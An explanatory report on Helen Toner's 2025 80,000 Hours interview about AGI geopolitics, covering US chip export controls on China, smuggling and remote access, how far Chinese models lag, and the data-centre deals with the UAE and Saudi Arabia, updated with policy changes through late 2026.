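# Helen Toner on AGI geopolitics, China and Gulf compute deals (80,000 Hours interview, 2025)

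## The interview and the background to it

*Helen Toner on the geopolitics of AGI in China and the Middle East* is episode 227 of The 80,000 Hours Podcast, a series of long interviews. 80,000 Hours, the non-profit that produces it, advises people on using their careers to work on large global problems. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The host, Rob Wiblin, interviewed Toner on 25 September 2025, and the episode came out on 5 November.

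The episode lasts about 2 hours 20 minutes, and geopolitics takes up roughly minutes 11 to 68. Wiblin and Toner discuss American limits on selling chips to China, whether it matters whose AI models the rest of the world uses, how much China's leaders care about AGI, why Washington and Beijing hardly talk about it, and whether China could steal American models. They then turn to the plans for very large data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. The rest of the episode is mostly about other subjects, such as OpenAI's corporate structure and the armed forces' use of AI, though a long chapter on whether AI will concentrate power also covers some of the same topics.

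The transcript is a safer guide to Toner's views than the notes Wiblin published with the episode, which are blunter than she was. The notes start from the premise that the US is racing China to AGI, which Toner questioned in the interview. Her worry about the Gulf deals depended on two conditions, that computing power will decide how powerful countries are and that the deals will actually give the ruling families access to the machines. The notes include only the first.

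### Toner and CSET

Toner grew up in Australia, studied chemical engineering and languages at the University of Melbourne, and later took a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown University in Washington. She worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, then spent nine months of 2018 in Beijing, learning Mandarin and studying the Chinese AI scene as a research affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. Since 2019 she has worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which she helped to found. She became its interim executive director on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, about three weeks before Wiblin interviewed her. Her CSET profile, *Helen Toner*, now gives her title as Executive Director.

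Many people also know Toner for her role at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. She joined its non-profit board in 2021, and in November 2023 she was one of the four board members who voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned to the post within days.

In *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, a ChinaTalk interview with Jordan Schneider, Toner described having her feet in two worlds: the AI safety community, where many people expect AGI soon and fear that it could end in catastrophe, and national-security Washington, where most of her staff belong. She said her staff are mostly not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming soon, will matter enormously and will arrive by scaling up computing power. This helps to explain why, in the 80,000 Hours interview, she tends to question the assumption before answering when Wiblin takes a particular future for granted.

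CSET is a think tank of about 50 people inside a university. Its researchers write for officials and legislators rather than for academic journals. They concentrate on a few technologies, mainly AI, semiconductors and biotechnology, and work with in-house data scientists and translators. As an example of what this makes possible, Toner cited a study of almost 3,000 AI tenders issued by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

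The researchers wanted to learn who supplies the PLA with AI, and what that reveals about "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's strategy for drawing private companies and universities into defence work. They used language models to read the contracts. Such projects also require a lot of dull name-matching. Toner gave an example from CSET's wider data work, in which software must link both "Google London" and "DeepMind" to Google. The suppliers included universities with no traditional link to defence and small, young companies, as well as the giant state-owned enterprises that have usually equipped the Chinese military. American trade restrictions that block sales only to the familiar state arms makers will therefore miss some of the PLA's AI suppliers. The tenders that outsiders can collect cover only part of what an army buys.

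Wiblin asked Toner who funds CSET's work, shortly after complaining about the people Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has paid to argue its side on export rules. Toner said CSET has "a large amount of funding from Open Philanthropy", her former employer. She said industry money makes up a very small part of the budget, and CSET keeps it separate so that the donor cannot influence the findings. She added that funders often say they support CSET because it does not tell them what they want to hear, and that audiences stop listening to any group that reaches the same conclusion in every paper, including groups worried about AI risk.

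She gave no figures for either source. According to Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, CSET was founded with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, the largest the foundation had made at that point. Wiblin also disclosed then that CSET's biggest donor was a supporter of 80,000 Hours, so in 2019 host and guest had a funder in common. Toner also has a different kind of interest, which may bear more directly on the chip debate. CSET's early research helped make the case for restricting China's access to chipmaking machines, so when she calls that policy sound, she is partly judging her own organisation's work.

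### What Toner said in 2019

That earlier interview, episode 61, came out on 17 July 2019, when CSET was a few months old. Wiblin and Harris's summary listed among its topics why talk of an AI "arms race" was premature. Wiblin said it seemed odd to speak of an arms race in a technology whose main use, as far as he could see, was recommending videos and music. Toner agreed, saying that the machine learning systems of the day were brittle and easy to fool, and that a battlefield is full of people trying to fool you. She called it "definitely premature" to put AI weapons at the centre of the discussion, which is a slightly narrower claim than the one in the summary.

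She also disliked the comparison with nuclear weapons. A country either can or cannot build a bomb, and others can try to count the bombs it has. Neither measure works for AI, which she expected to spread gradually into all kinds of software. She thought electricity was a closer match because it changed how armies communicated, moved and supplied themselves, and it would be strange to ask which country "got" it first.

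Toner had recently testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Her main message was that AI is not a discrete product that the US can keep within its borders. Researchers publish almost everything, and anyone can download the tools. She suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" in a proposed restriction to see whether it still made sense. She feared that clumsy controls would fail to contain the research and would drive good researchers abroad.

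Some of this has aged. When Wiblin asked in 2019 about machines that could reason in general, Toner said the subject was no part of her day job, though it was interesting to read about at weekends. By 2025 AGI was in the title of the episode, and she was hiring someone to lead research on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems in existence at a given time. Her support for some export controls looks like another reversal, but I would be wrong to call it one

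The 2019 warning was about ideas and code, which anyone can copy for free, but chips are physical objects that are expensive, hard to make, and can be stopped by a government at a border.

### Chips, training and running models

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called model weights, with instructions for combining them. It works almost entirely by multiplying and adding those numbers. An ordinary processor does calculations largely one after another. AI chips do huge numbers of them at once and reduce the work by using less precise numbers, as CSET's *AI Chips* explained in 2020.

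Developers need that arithmetic both to train a model and to run it. In training, a computer processes enormous amounts of text or other data, repeatedly measuring how far the model's output is from what it should be and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. For a frontier model, this can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. When the trained model is run, which engineers call inference, the weights stay fixed and the chips calculate an answer to a user's question. One answer takes little computation, but a popular service has to produce answers for millions of people all day. So a country that got hold of somebody else's weights would not have to train the model, but it would still need a great many chips to put it to wide use.

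This capacity is called compute, and it is the AI industry's largest expense. Chips and the computing time to run them make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies that give a breakdown, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI.

Only a few companies design the chips. Nvidia, an American firm, accounted for about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and for over 66% of their computing capacity. Google came second, mostly with chips for its own data centres, followed by Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei, whose share in 2025 was about 6%. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts shipments of the H100, Nvidia's most advanced chip of 2024, at 1.5 to 2 million that year. According to press reports, the Gulf deals involved hundreds of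 thousands of a newer, more powerful chip.

Most AI chip designers have no factories of their own. They send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the US make most of the fast memory packaged with the chips. TSMC depends on chipmaking equipment, the machines and design software needed to produce advanced chips. The most complex of these machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print features smaller than a virus onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. A government that wants to slow a rival can therefore withhold either finished chips or the equipment needed to make them.

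The buyers are mostly American technology giants. Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). They keep buying partly because chips become outdated quickly. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Epoch AI found that a leading chip typically drops out of frontier training about four years after its release. A country that loses access to new chips can keep using its old ones, but at a growing cost disadvantage.

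### US policy in September 2025

When Toner and Wiblin spoke, American policy on selling AI chips to China was inconsistent. Before October 2022, the US had export controls (rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a government licence for them) on some chipmaking equipment and some Chinese companies. That month it extended them to advanced AI chips for China generally, and officials have since given several different reasons for doing so. It tightened the rules in 2023, and in April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a chip Nvidia sold specifically to the Chinese market. Then the Trump administration changed course. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales in China. Press coverage collected in CSET's *Supply Chain* treats this deal as a softening of the controls in return for money. By Toner's account, David Sacks, the White House adviser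 on AI, was openly defining victory over China as a bigger share of the chip market. Meanwhile, the Chinese government had just decided to keep out the same Nvidia chips that Washington was arguing about selling. The administration had also approved large data centres with Nvidia chips in the Gulf, but Toner understood those deals to be provisional, with the details still to be worked out.

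## Chip export controls and how far behind China is

Toner judges an export control by asking what the buyer will do if the seller refuses. Her example in the 80,000 Hours interview was light bulbs. If a government forbade its companies to sell bulbs to a rival, the rival would buy them elsewhere, because factories all over the world make them, and only the companies that lost the sale would suffer. A control can work where there are very few suppliers and a new one would be hard to create.

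### Chipmaking equipment

ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines are a clear chokepoint, because Chinese factories that cannot buy them from ASML have no other supplier. Each machine is so large that shipping it to Taiwan takes several jumbo jets. Toner also counts electronic design automation, the software engineers use to lay out a chip's circuits, as a chokepoint because it comes mostly from American companies.

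Toner called the case for controlling chipmaking equipment "really straightforward, really solid". Without the equipment, China struggles to build its own supply chain and has to keep buying American chips, which gives the US and its allies an advantage without doing much harm to the Chinese economy. This argument works only if China can still buy the chips. If Washington withholds them too, Chinese companies have much less American supply to depend on, so a chip ban needs a separate justification.

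Wiblin was surprised that the equipment controls had not antagonised China much. Toner replied that by 2015 at the latest, Chinese officials already assumed that the US would cut them off and that they would have to make their own chips. The first Trump administration confirmed their fears by acting against the Chinese technology companies ZTE and Huawei. She thought the equipment controls had added little to this mistrust. The chip controls had added some, though she noted that China's response at the time was fairly mild.

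She complains that Washington has neglected equipment controls, the stronger of the two policies. Officials enforced them without much rigour while arguing about chips, and her colleagues wonder why the government has granted so many licences. Congress has since considered the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own rules into line, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. An earlier version banned companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission. The bill was not yet law on 4 December 2026. A lot of equipment still goes to China, and ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from there.

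### What the chip controls are for

Toner finds the chip controls harder to judge, partly because their supporters have never agreed on what they should achieve. She said that for some years "China bad" was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on, and a politician could back a policy that hurt China without explaining how to tell whether it was working. She listed three aims that officials have put forward in turn. The last column below spells out what success would mean under each.

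| Stated aim | What it implies for policy | How one would know it had worked |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips from China's armed forces and from use in human rights abuses | Restrict the small chips that go into drones and other equipment, and the modest ones that can recognise faces and speech | Chinese weapons and surveillance systems are worse for lack of chips |
| Stop China from building very advanced AI | Keep Chinese developers from gathering large numbers of the best data-centre chips | Chinese frontier models fall further behind, or Chinese companies cannot run them at scale |
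| Win a larger share of the chip market, as David Sacks argued | Sell China as many chips as possible | American companies supply more of the chips China buys |

Early messaging about the controls focused on the military and human rights, but Toner said astute observers soon noticed that the controls were poorly suited to those aims. Drones do not carry data-centre chips, and a government does not need an enormous computing cluster for facial recognition. She thought slowing advanced AI made the most sense as an aim, because restricting large collections of the best chips suits that purpose.

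Selling 100,000 Nvidia chips to a Chinese company would be a success under Sacks's aim of market share, but a failure if the aim were to slow Chinese AI. Two officials with these different aims could agree on every fact about the sale and still disagree about whether the policy was working.

### Whether a ban helps Huawei

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes the best-known case against the controls. He argues that they could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

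In the strongest version of the argument against export controls, Chinese AI companies that cannot spend their large chip budgets with Nvidia spend them with Huawei, and much of the money reaches SMIC, China's best chip manufacturer. Both companies then have more to invest in research. They also gain customers who must put up with the faults of early products and help fix them, and engineers who used to write software for Nvidia's chips learn to write it for Huawei's. China ends up with a strong chip industry that it might otherwise have lacked, and Washington loses the leverage of being able to cut off supplies.

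Huang gains from selling more chips, but the other side has commercial interests too. Dario Amodei, who opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, runs Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with Chinese developers.

Toner took Huang's argument seriously. She said that helping Huawei and SMIC was the big thing to avoid, but that how much the controls help them is "an empirical question that I haven't seen very good answers to". Opponents of the controls tend to assume that the effect is large, while supporters assume that it is small because the Chinese government was already pouring hundreds of billions of dollars into the industry, which was still struggling. Toner agreed that the industry was heavily subsidized and struggling, but she did not treat this as settling the question. I think she was right, because subsidies and customers are different kinds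 of help. A government can pay for a factory more easily than it can make AI companies want a worse chip.

Shortly before the interview, however, the Chinese government had gone some way towards doing that by keeping out Nvidia's chips. Wiblin asked how it could be smart both for the US to deny China the chips and for China to deny them to itself. Toner suspected a bargaining move. Most governments had learned that President Trump likes deals that begin with an enormous opening bid, and Beijing might be telling the Americans, "You're going to have to beg us to buy your chips". If so, she said, it seemed to be working, because Washington's response was that the US should let China buy them.

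Later events only partly fit that reading. The administration improved its offer by agreeing to sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that very few had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August the Chinese government was issuing import licences case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's American licence covered up to about 100,000 chips, and Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland.

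Beijing seems to be rationing Nvidia chips, allowing some for the companies that most need them and keeping the rest of the home market for Chinese suppliers. If it had only been holding out for a better offer, it would probably have taken the chips once it got one. Rationing also suggests an answer to Wiblin's puzzle, which is that Washington is mainly worried about who leads in AI over the next few years, while Beijing may accept slower AI progress in that time in return for a chip industry that nobody can cut off.

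This counts against Huang's argument, since Huawei got a protected market while Washington was willing to allow sales. Huang could reply that Beijing closed its market to Nvidia only because years of American controls had convinced it not to rely on the company. But if Toner is right about 2015, Chinese officials had reached that conclusion long before the US restricted AI chips.

### Announced chips and real output

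Toner thinks people overrate China's chip industry because they read about a new chip's performance without asking who made it or how many more the company can make. Her main example was Huawei. She said that after American rules barred TSMC from manufacturing for Huawei, Huawei set up a front company and sent TSMC designs that were clearly for Huawei chips. TSMC made them in large numbers. Toner did not know whether TSMC had deliberately ignored the signs or lacked the checks to notice them.

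She was unsure of some details, including whether TSMC supplied finished chips or only dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits before a factory packages them with memory and connections. Either way, Huawei had a large stockpile that it could sell as evidence of its own sophistication. A stockpile can supply impressive products until it runs out, but it shows very little about how many advanced chips SMIC can make. For the same reason, Huawei's roughly 6% share of the AI chip market in 2025 may overstate what Chinese factories can produce.

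Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, gave a lower figure for production in a talk at Harvard in October 2026. He said China makes only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He also said that smuggling and remote access, meaning the use of chips in other countries over the internet, bring China's effective share closer to 40%. These are round numbers from a public talk, and a count of chips ignores how powerful each one is. If they are roughly right, Chinese companies get about nine-tenths of their AI computing from chips that China did not make.

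Other evidence also points to a lot of smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, more than a typical large nuclear reactor produces, had ended up in China. Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

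In applying Toner's test, she and Wiblin mostly considered whether buyers who were denied Nvidia chips would turn to Huawei. They barely discussed smuggling, which many buyers used to get Nvidia chips anyway. Chips, like light bulbs, are easier to smuggle than lithography machines. Nvidia has sold millions of chips around the world, and a server is far easier to hide than a machine that fills several jumbo jets. The smuggling also suggests that Huawei could not supply enough good chips, since companies would be unlikely to take the risk if they could buy what they needed in China.

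### The rules on Nvidia sales

*Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the Trump administration's ban on the H20 lasted only three months. Later in 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200. The chips passed through the US on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

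In November 2026, Huang stepped down after reports of a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that the US government suspects Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips and the executive of spying for Beijing, which Beijing denies. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later, but by then both the company and the government had acted.

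Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that the company had sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the third quarter. American rules still allow H200 sales case by case, so stopping shipments was Nvidia's own decision.

The government's new rule took effect on 19 November and deals mainly with remote access. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent time on the same chip in a data centre abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The threshold is 12 million units of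 "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That is roughly 750 H200s by Nvidia's published specifications, far fewer than the many thousands that developers use to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above that level have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for American companies operating there, because officials fear that buyers in those countries will pass the chips on. To guard against the kind of trick that Huawei played on TSMC, manufacturers must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and they now have fewer ways to show it when Washington has not approved the designer. According to the Bureau of Industry and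 Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, although the bureau normally runs export controls.

Congress may go further. Besides the MATCH Act, leaders of both houses have agreed to attach two chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for chips sold abroad. If all three bills pass, a president will find it much harder to trade chip access for other things,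 as Trump did with the H200.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, Toner and her co-authors estimated that China was two to three years behind the US in AI. The figure came from Chinese investors and others in the country, and they used it to argue that fear of being overtaken was a poor reason not to regulate American AI companies. In the 2025 interview, Toner stood by that argument but said the estimate was "clearly not right anymore" and put the gap at six to 12 months.

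Toner estimated the gap by comparing reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The smallest gap she knew of was three months, between OpenAI's first such model, o1, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 impressed her, but she cited an argument by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, that this was the easiest moment to catch up because the method was new and nobody had yet put much computing power into it. OpenAI then scaled it up to make o3, which Toner said it previewed in December 2024 and released in January. As far as she knew, no Chinese company had shown anything as good by late September 2025, so the gap was at least nine months.

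Some of these dates need correcting. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version in December. R1 followed in January 2025, about four months after the preview and less than two after the full version. OpenAI released only o3-mini, a smaller model, that January, and the full o3 came out in April. The nine-month gap is right if counted from the December preview of o3, but from the full release it was only about five months. Toner's range still holds, though the case for its upper end is weaker. She also warned that such comparisons are rough, because OpenAI sells a complete product that is good at using tools, while DeepSeek publishes a model for others to build on.

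The most prominent Chinese model since then is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026 and soon made available for anyone to download. Moonshot presented it as comparable to the best American models. But the British and American governments' AI testing institutes found its hacking ability "significantly below" the frontier in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

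In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained the most serious kind of control, the ability to run any code, in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. In another test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models averaged between 28 and 29. K3 did complete the attack once in ten attempts. It also beat GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, in both tests.

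The institutes described these results as preliminary and gave no figure in months, and hacking is only one skill. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, read their findings as a lag of about six months. In the council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), he put China's overall lag at six to eight months. Sullivan's estimate in October was "somewhere in the order of six months or so". Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition and spoke at the same event, called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

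Toner said she could imagine lengthening her estimate if Chinese companies took much longer to match o3. A year later, estimates are at the lower end of her range. Chinese developers did not keep up by relying on Chinese chips, so these estimates do not necessarily show that the chip controls failed. According to the White House, Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data it had illicitly extracted from American models by sending them huge numbers of questions. McGuire noted that K3 is too large to run on an ordinary computer, and that almost all the cloud chips able to run it come from American companies.

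McGuire concludes that China is becoming more dependent on American technology and that Washington should therefore cut off China's access to computing power. Huang also argues from China's dependence, but wants to preserve it by selling China more chips. China's six-month lag occurs with heavy smuggling and easy access to rented chips, so it does not show how far behind China would be if the US enforced its controls.

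## Data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

While US officials debated how tightly to limit AI chip sales to China, they were also deciding how many chips to allow the UAE and Saudi Arabia, two friendly Gulf monarchies. On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for an AI campus with 5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Saudi Arabia launched a state-backed AI company, Humain, the same month.

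### What the governments announced

G42, an Emirati AI company, was to build the campus on ten square miles of Abu Dhabi and operate it with several American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The governments reserved the computing power for American "hyperscalers" (large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft) and other approved cloud providers. The UAE promised strict measures to stop the technology from reaching anyone else.

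The first gigawatt is a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the US, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

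Toner cited reports that the UAE would get "hundreds of thousands" of next-generation Nvidia chips. The planned electricity supply makes that plausible. Humain expects an 84-megawatt expansion to hold about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That is about 3 kilowatts per chip, including the equipment around it. At that rate, Stargate UAE would hold roughly 320,000 chips and the full campus about 1.6 million, though newer chips may need more power.

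Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain. The company sells AI products and computing power, and its partners include Nvidia, AMD, Amazon's cloud business and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). Humain plans more than 6 GW of capacity in the kingdom, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *Gulf data centre projects move forward despite war risks* (2026).

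### Why Toner's verdict depends on control

Toner saw a natural trade in these deals. A data centre needs chips, energy, and land with permission to build on it. The US has the chips, but she called permitting there "a nightmare" and said the grid was struggling. The Gulf states have plenty of land, sunlight and oil, so American companies could build more computing capacity there than at home. This argument assumes that power and permits are scarcer than chips. If Nvidia cannot make enough chips to fill the American data centres that are ready for them, sending chips to Abu Dhabi leaves fewer for the US.

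One of the two main dangers Toner saw was the Gulf states' ties with China, which include joint military exercises and close personal and commercial relationships with Chinese leaders. China might use those ties to get access to advanced chips or to reverse-engineer them. Reverse engineering seems the smaller worry, because smugglers have already taken many Nvidia chips into China and Chinese manufacturers lack the equipment to make copies.

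The other danger is that the host governments are autocracies. Most people know this about Saudi Arabia, Toner said, mentioning the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. (She placed it in a Saudi embassy, but Saudi agents killed him in the consulate in Istanbul.) She thought people were less aware of it in the UAE, which many associate with skyscrapers and indoor skiing. The UAE bans political parties, holds mass trials of dissidents and persecutes their families. Citizens can vote for half the members of one national body, which has no formal power. The economy depends on migrant workers with few rights, some of whom Toner described as essentially forced labourers.

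How much either danger matters depends on who controls the machines. Toner had heard people compare American data centres in the Gulf to American military bases there. At such a site, an American company would own the chips, employ everyone with physical access to them and decide whose programs run on them, while the host country supplied land and electricity. Toner thought this arrangement might have few drawbacks, although the host could still cut off the power.

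If rights to a data centre were shared, a local company might own the building and some of the chips while American companies used the rest. The American companies would then need to know who could log in or enter the building, and whether their partner was lending its share to anyone else. If the host government could use the chips freely, it could, for example, monitor its own population or try to build AGI.

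Under the May 2025 terms, the Abu Dhabi campus fell between the military-base model and shared rights. American cloud companies would use most or all of the machines, but a company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser would build the site and help run it.

### What the UAE can now buy

In July 2026 the Commerce Department went much further. Its new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, import advanced AI chips without a licence. The rule does not limit how many chips they may buy.

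Eight American companies can also bring chips into the UAE without a licence: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and another Emirati AI company, Core42, have the same right until 6 April 2027. To keep it after that, they must become American companies or get new approval. Moving G42's legal home to the US would give American regulators firmer authority over it, but would not by itself change who controls it.

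Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. The agencies' approval does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors, and older bans on particular uses and users still apply. The US has not abolished licensing for the UAE, despite the impression some press reports gave. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains that the exceptions work only for recipients that the US government has approved by name. For AI chips, however, the approved list already includes the whole Emirati government.

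Toner had worried about deals that gave ruling families access to world-class supercomputers. The rule removes the main American legal obstacle to such access, at least in the UAE, whether or not the government has yet bought many chips for itself.

The rule's conditions mostly concern who receives the goods and whether the recipients might pass them on. The rule adds no conditions on how Emirati agencies treat the people they govern. In *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism*, Toukan (2025) had already complained that American AI partnerships in the Gulf came with only "commercial-grade security safeguards". She pointed out that governments in the region have a record of using technology for surveillance and to repress critics abroad.

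The rule also promises favourable treatment for licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called on the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify about it. The investment gives outsiders a reason to doubt that officials considered only the national interest, though it does not prove that MGX bought favourable treatment.

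### Would China sell if the US did not?

Companies that want to sell to the Gulf often argue that China is waiting to offer the same deal. Wiblin objected that "China can't even make the chips!", and Toner agreed. She said China was struggling to meet its own demand and could not possibly have supplied the Gulf with hundreds of thousands of comparable chips.

The numbers support her. Jake Sullivan estimated that China makes about 4% as many chips as Nvidia. Nvidia had shipped roughly 10 million AI chips by late 2025, and 4% of that is 400,000, not much more than Stargate UAE alone would need. Chinese AI companies, which go to great lengths to get chips, would also have to do without any that were sent to the Gulf.

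A better argument for the deals concerns the longer term. In an extract from a *Foreign Policy* article, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, presented the UAE and Saudi Arabia as future suppliers of AI services to emerging markets across Asia and Africa. Both had shown a clear preference for American technology and were investing in AI infrastructure in the US. If Washington turned them away because they are not democracies, the institute argued, China would quickly fill the gap.

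This could happen even if China cannot match Nvidia's output today. Gulf money could help Huawei expand, and Chinese companies could supply models and engineers long before they had many chips to spare. Defenders can also point out that the UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China, which it might not have done if the US had refused to sell. The US already treats the UAE as a major defence partner, so it is not obvious why the US should trust the country with advanced weapons but not chips.

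Toner would presumably reply to that last point that, if AI companies are right about AGI, large amounts of compute will matter more than a few extra aircraft. The vacuum argument also does not easily explain why the terms became so generous. China could not make a comparable offer, so American negotiators could have insisted on American control of the machines. In justifying the July rule, the Commerce Department stressed the UAE's help against Iran and its investments in the US, which Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, put at over $1 trillion.

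### Renting instead of selling

CNAS and Lennart Heim, a specialist in compute policy, have proposed a different approach, which Wiblin summed up as "rent, don't sell". American companies would keep ownership of the chips and sell access to them over the internet. If a customer used the chips for something dangerous, the company could cut off its access, which is impossible once the customer has the chips in its own building.

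Toner thought the argument was "pretty good" but said it depended on the aim. Using Chinese customers as her example, she said renting makes sense for a government that wants American companies to earn money from them while watching for worrying uses. A government that wanted only to maximise revenue would probably sell the chips, and one that wanted to limit China's access as far as possible would neither sell nor rent.

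Wiblin thought that even a close ally such as the UK would feel vulnerable if it could only rent Nvidia chips, because Washington could cut it off at any time. It might then look for another supplier, and the main alternative is China. Toner said that, as with the controls on China, nobody knew how much this would help Chinese suppliers, and that some countries might be content to rent. Renting would also leave more of the world's compute under American control. Toner agreed that this was probably a drawback, though she had not thought about it much.

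Owners also have to check what their customers are doing. The White House's account of Kimi K3's training in Thailand suggests that keeping chips outside China is not enough. The November 2026 rule on remote access is aimed at this problem.

For the Gulf, renting would have been close to the military-base model. The July rule allows both approaches, since American companies can run their own data centres in the UAE and the government can buy chips outright.

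### Soft power and the American AI stack

Supporters of the deals also want as much of the world as possible to use American AI. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2025 that "we want the whole world on the US stack", from chips to services like ChatGPT. Hendrix (2025), in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*, noted that senators of both parties seemed to agree.

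Wiblin did not see why it should matter to American security which chatbot someone in Brazil uses, and suspected that AI companies were presenting a commercial interest as a security concern. Toner thought the argument had some merit if its supporters meant soft power, a country's ability to influence others by being attractive to them. She compared AI to Hollywood films and American music, and thought America clearly gains when foreigners enjoy them, though it is hard to say exactly how. Wide use of American AI could similarly help the US shape technical standards and build relationships.

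However, she did not think this justified helping other countries build enormous supercomputers. Governments and large companies usually want a system that does a particular job, and they need engineers to fit it into their procurement rules, software and public services. They often do not need the most advanced model, let alone hundreds of thousands of chips.

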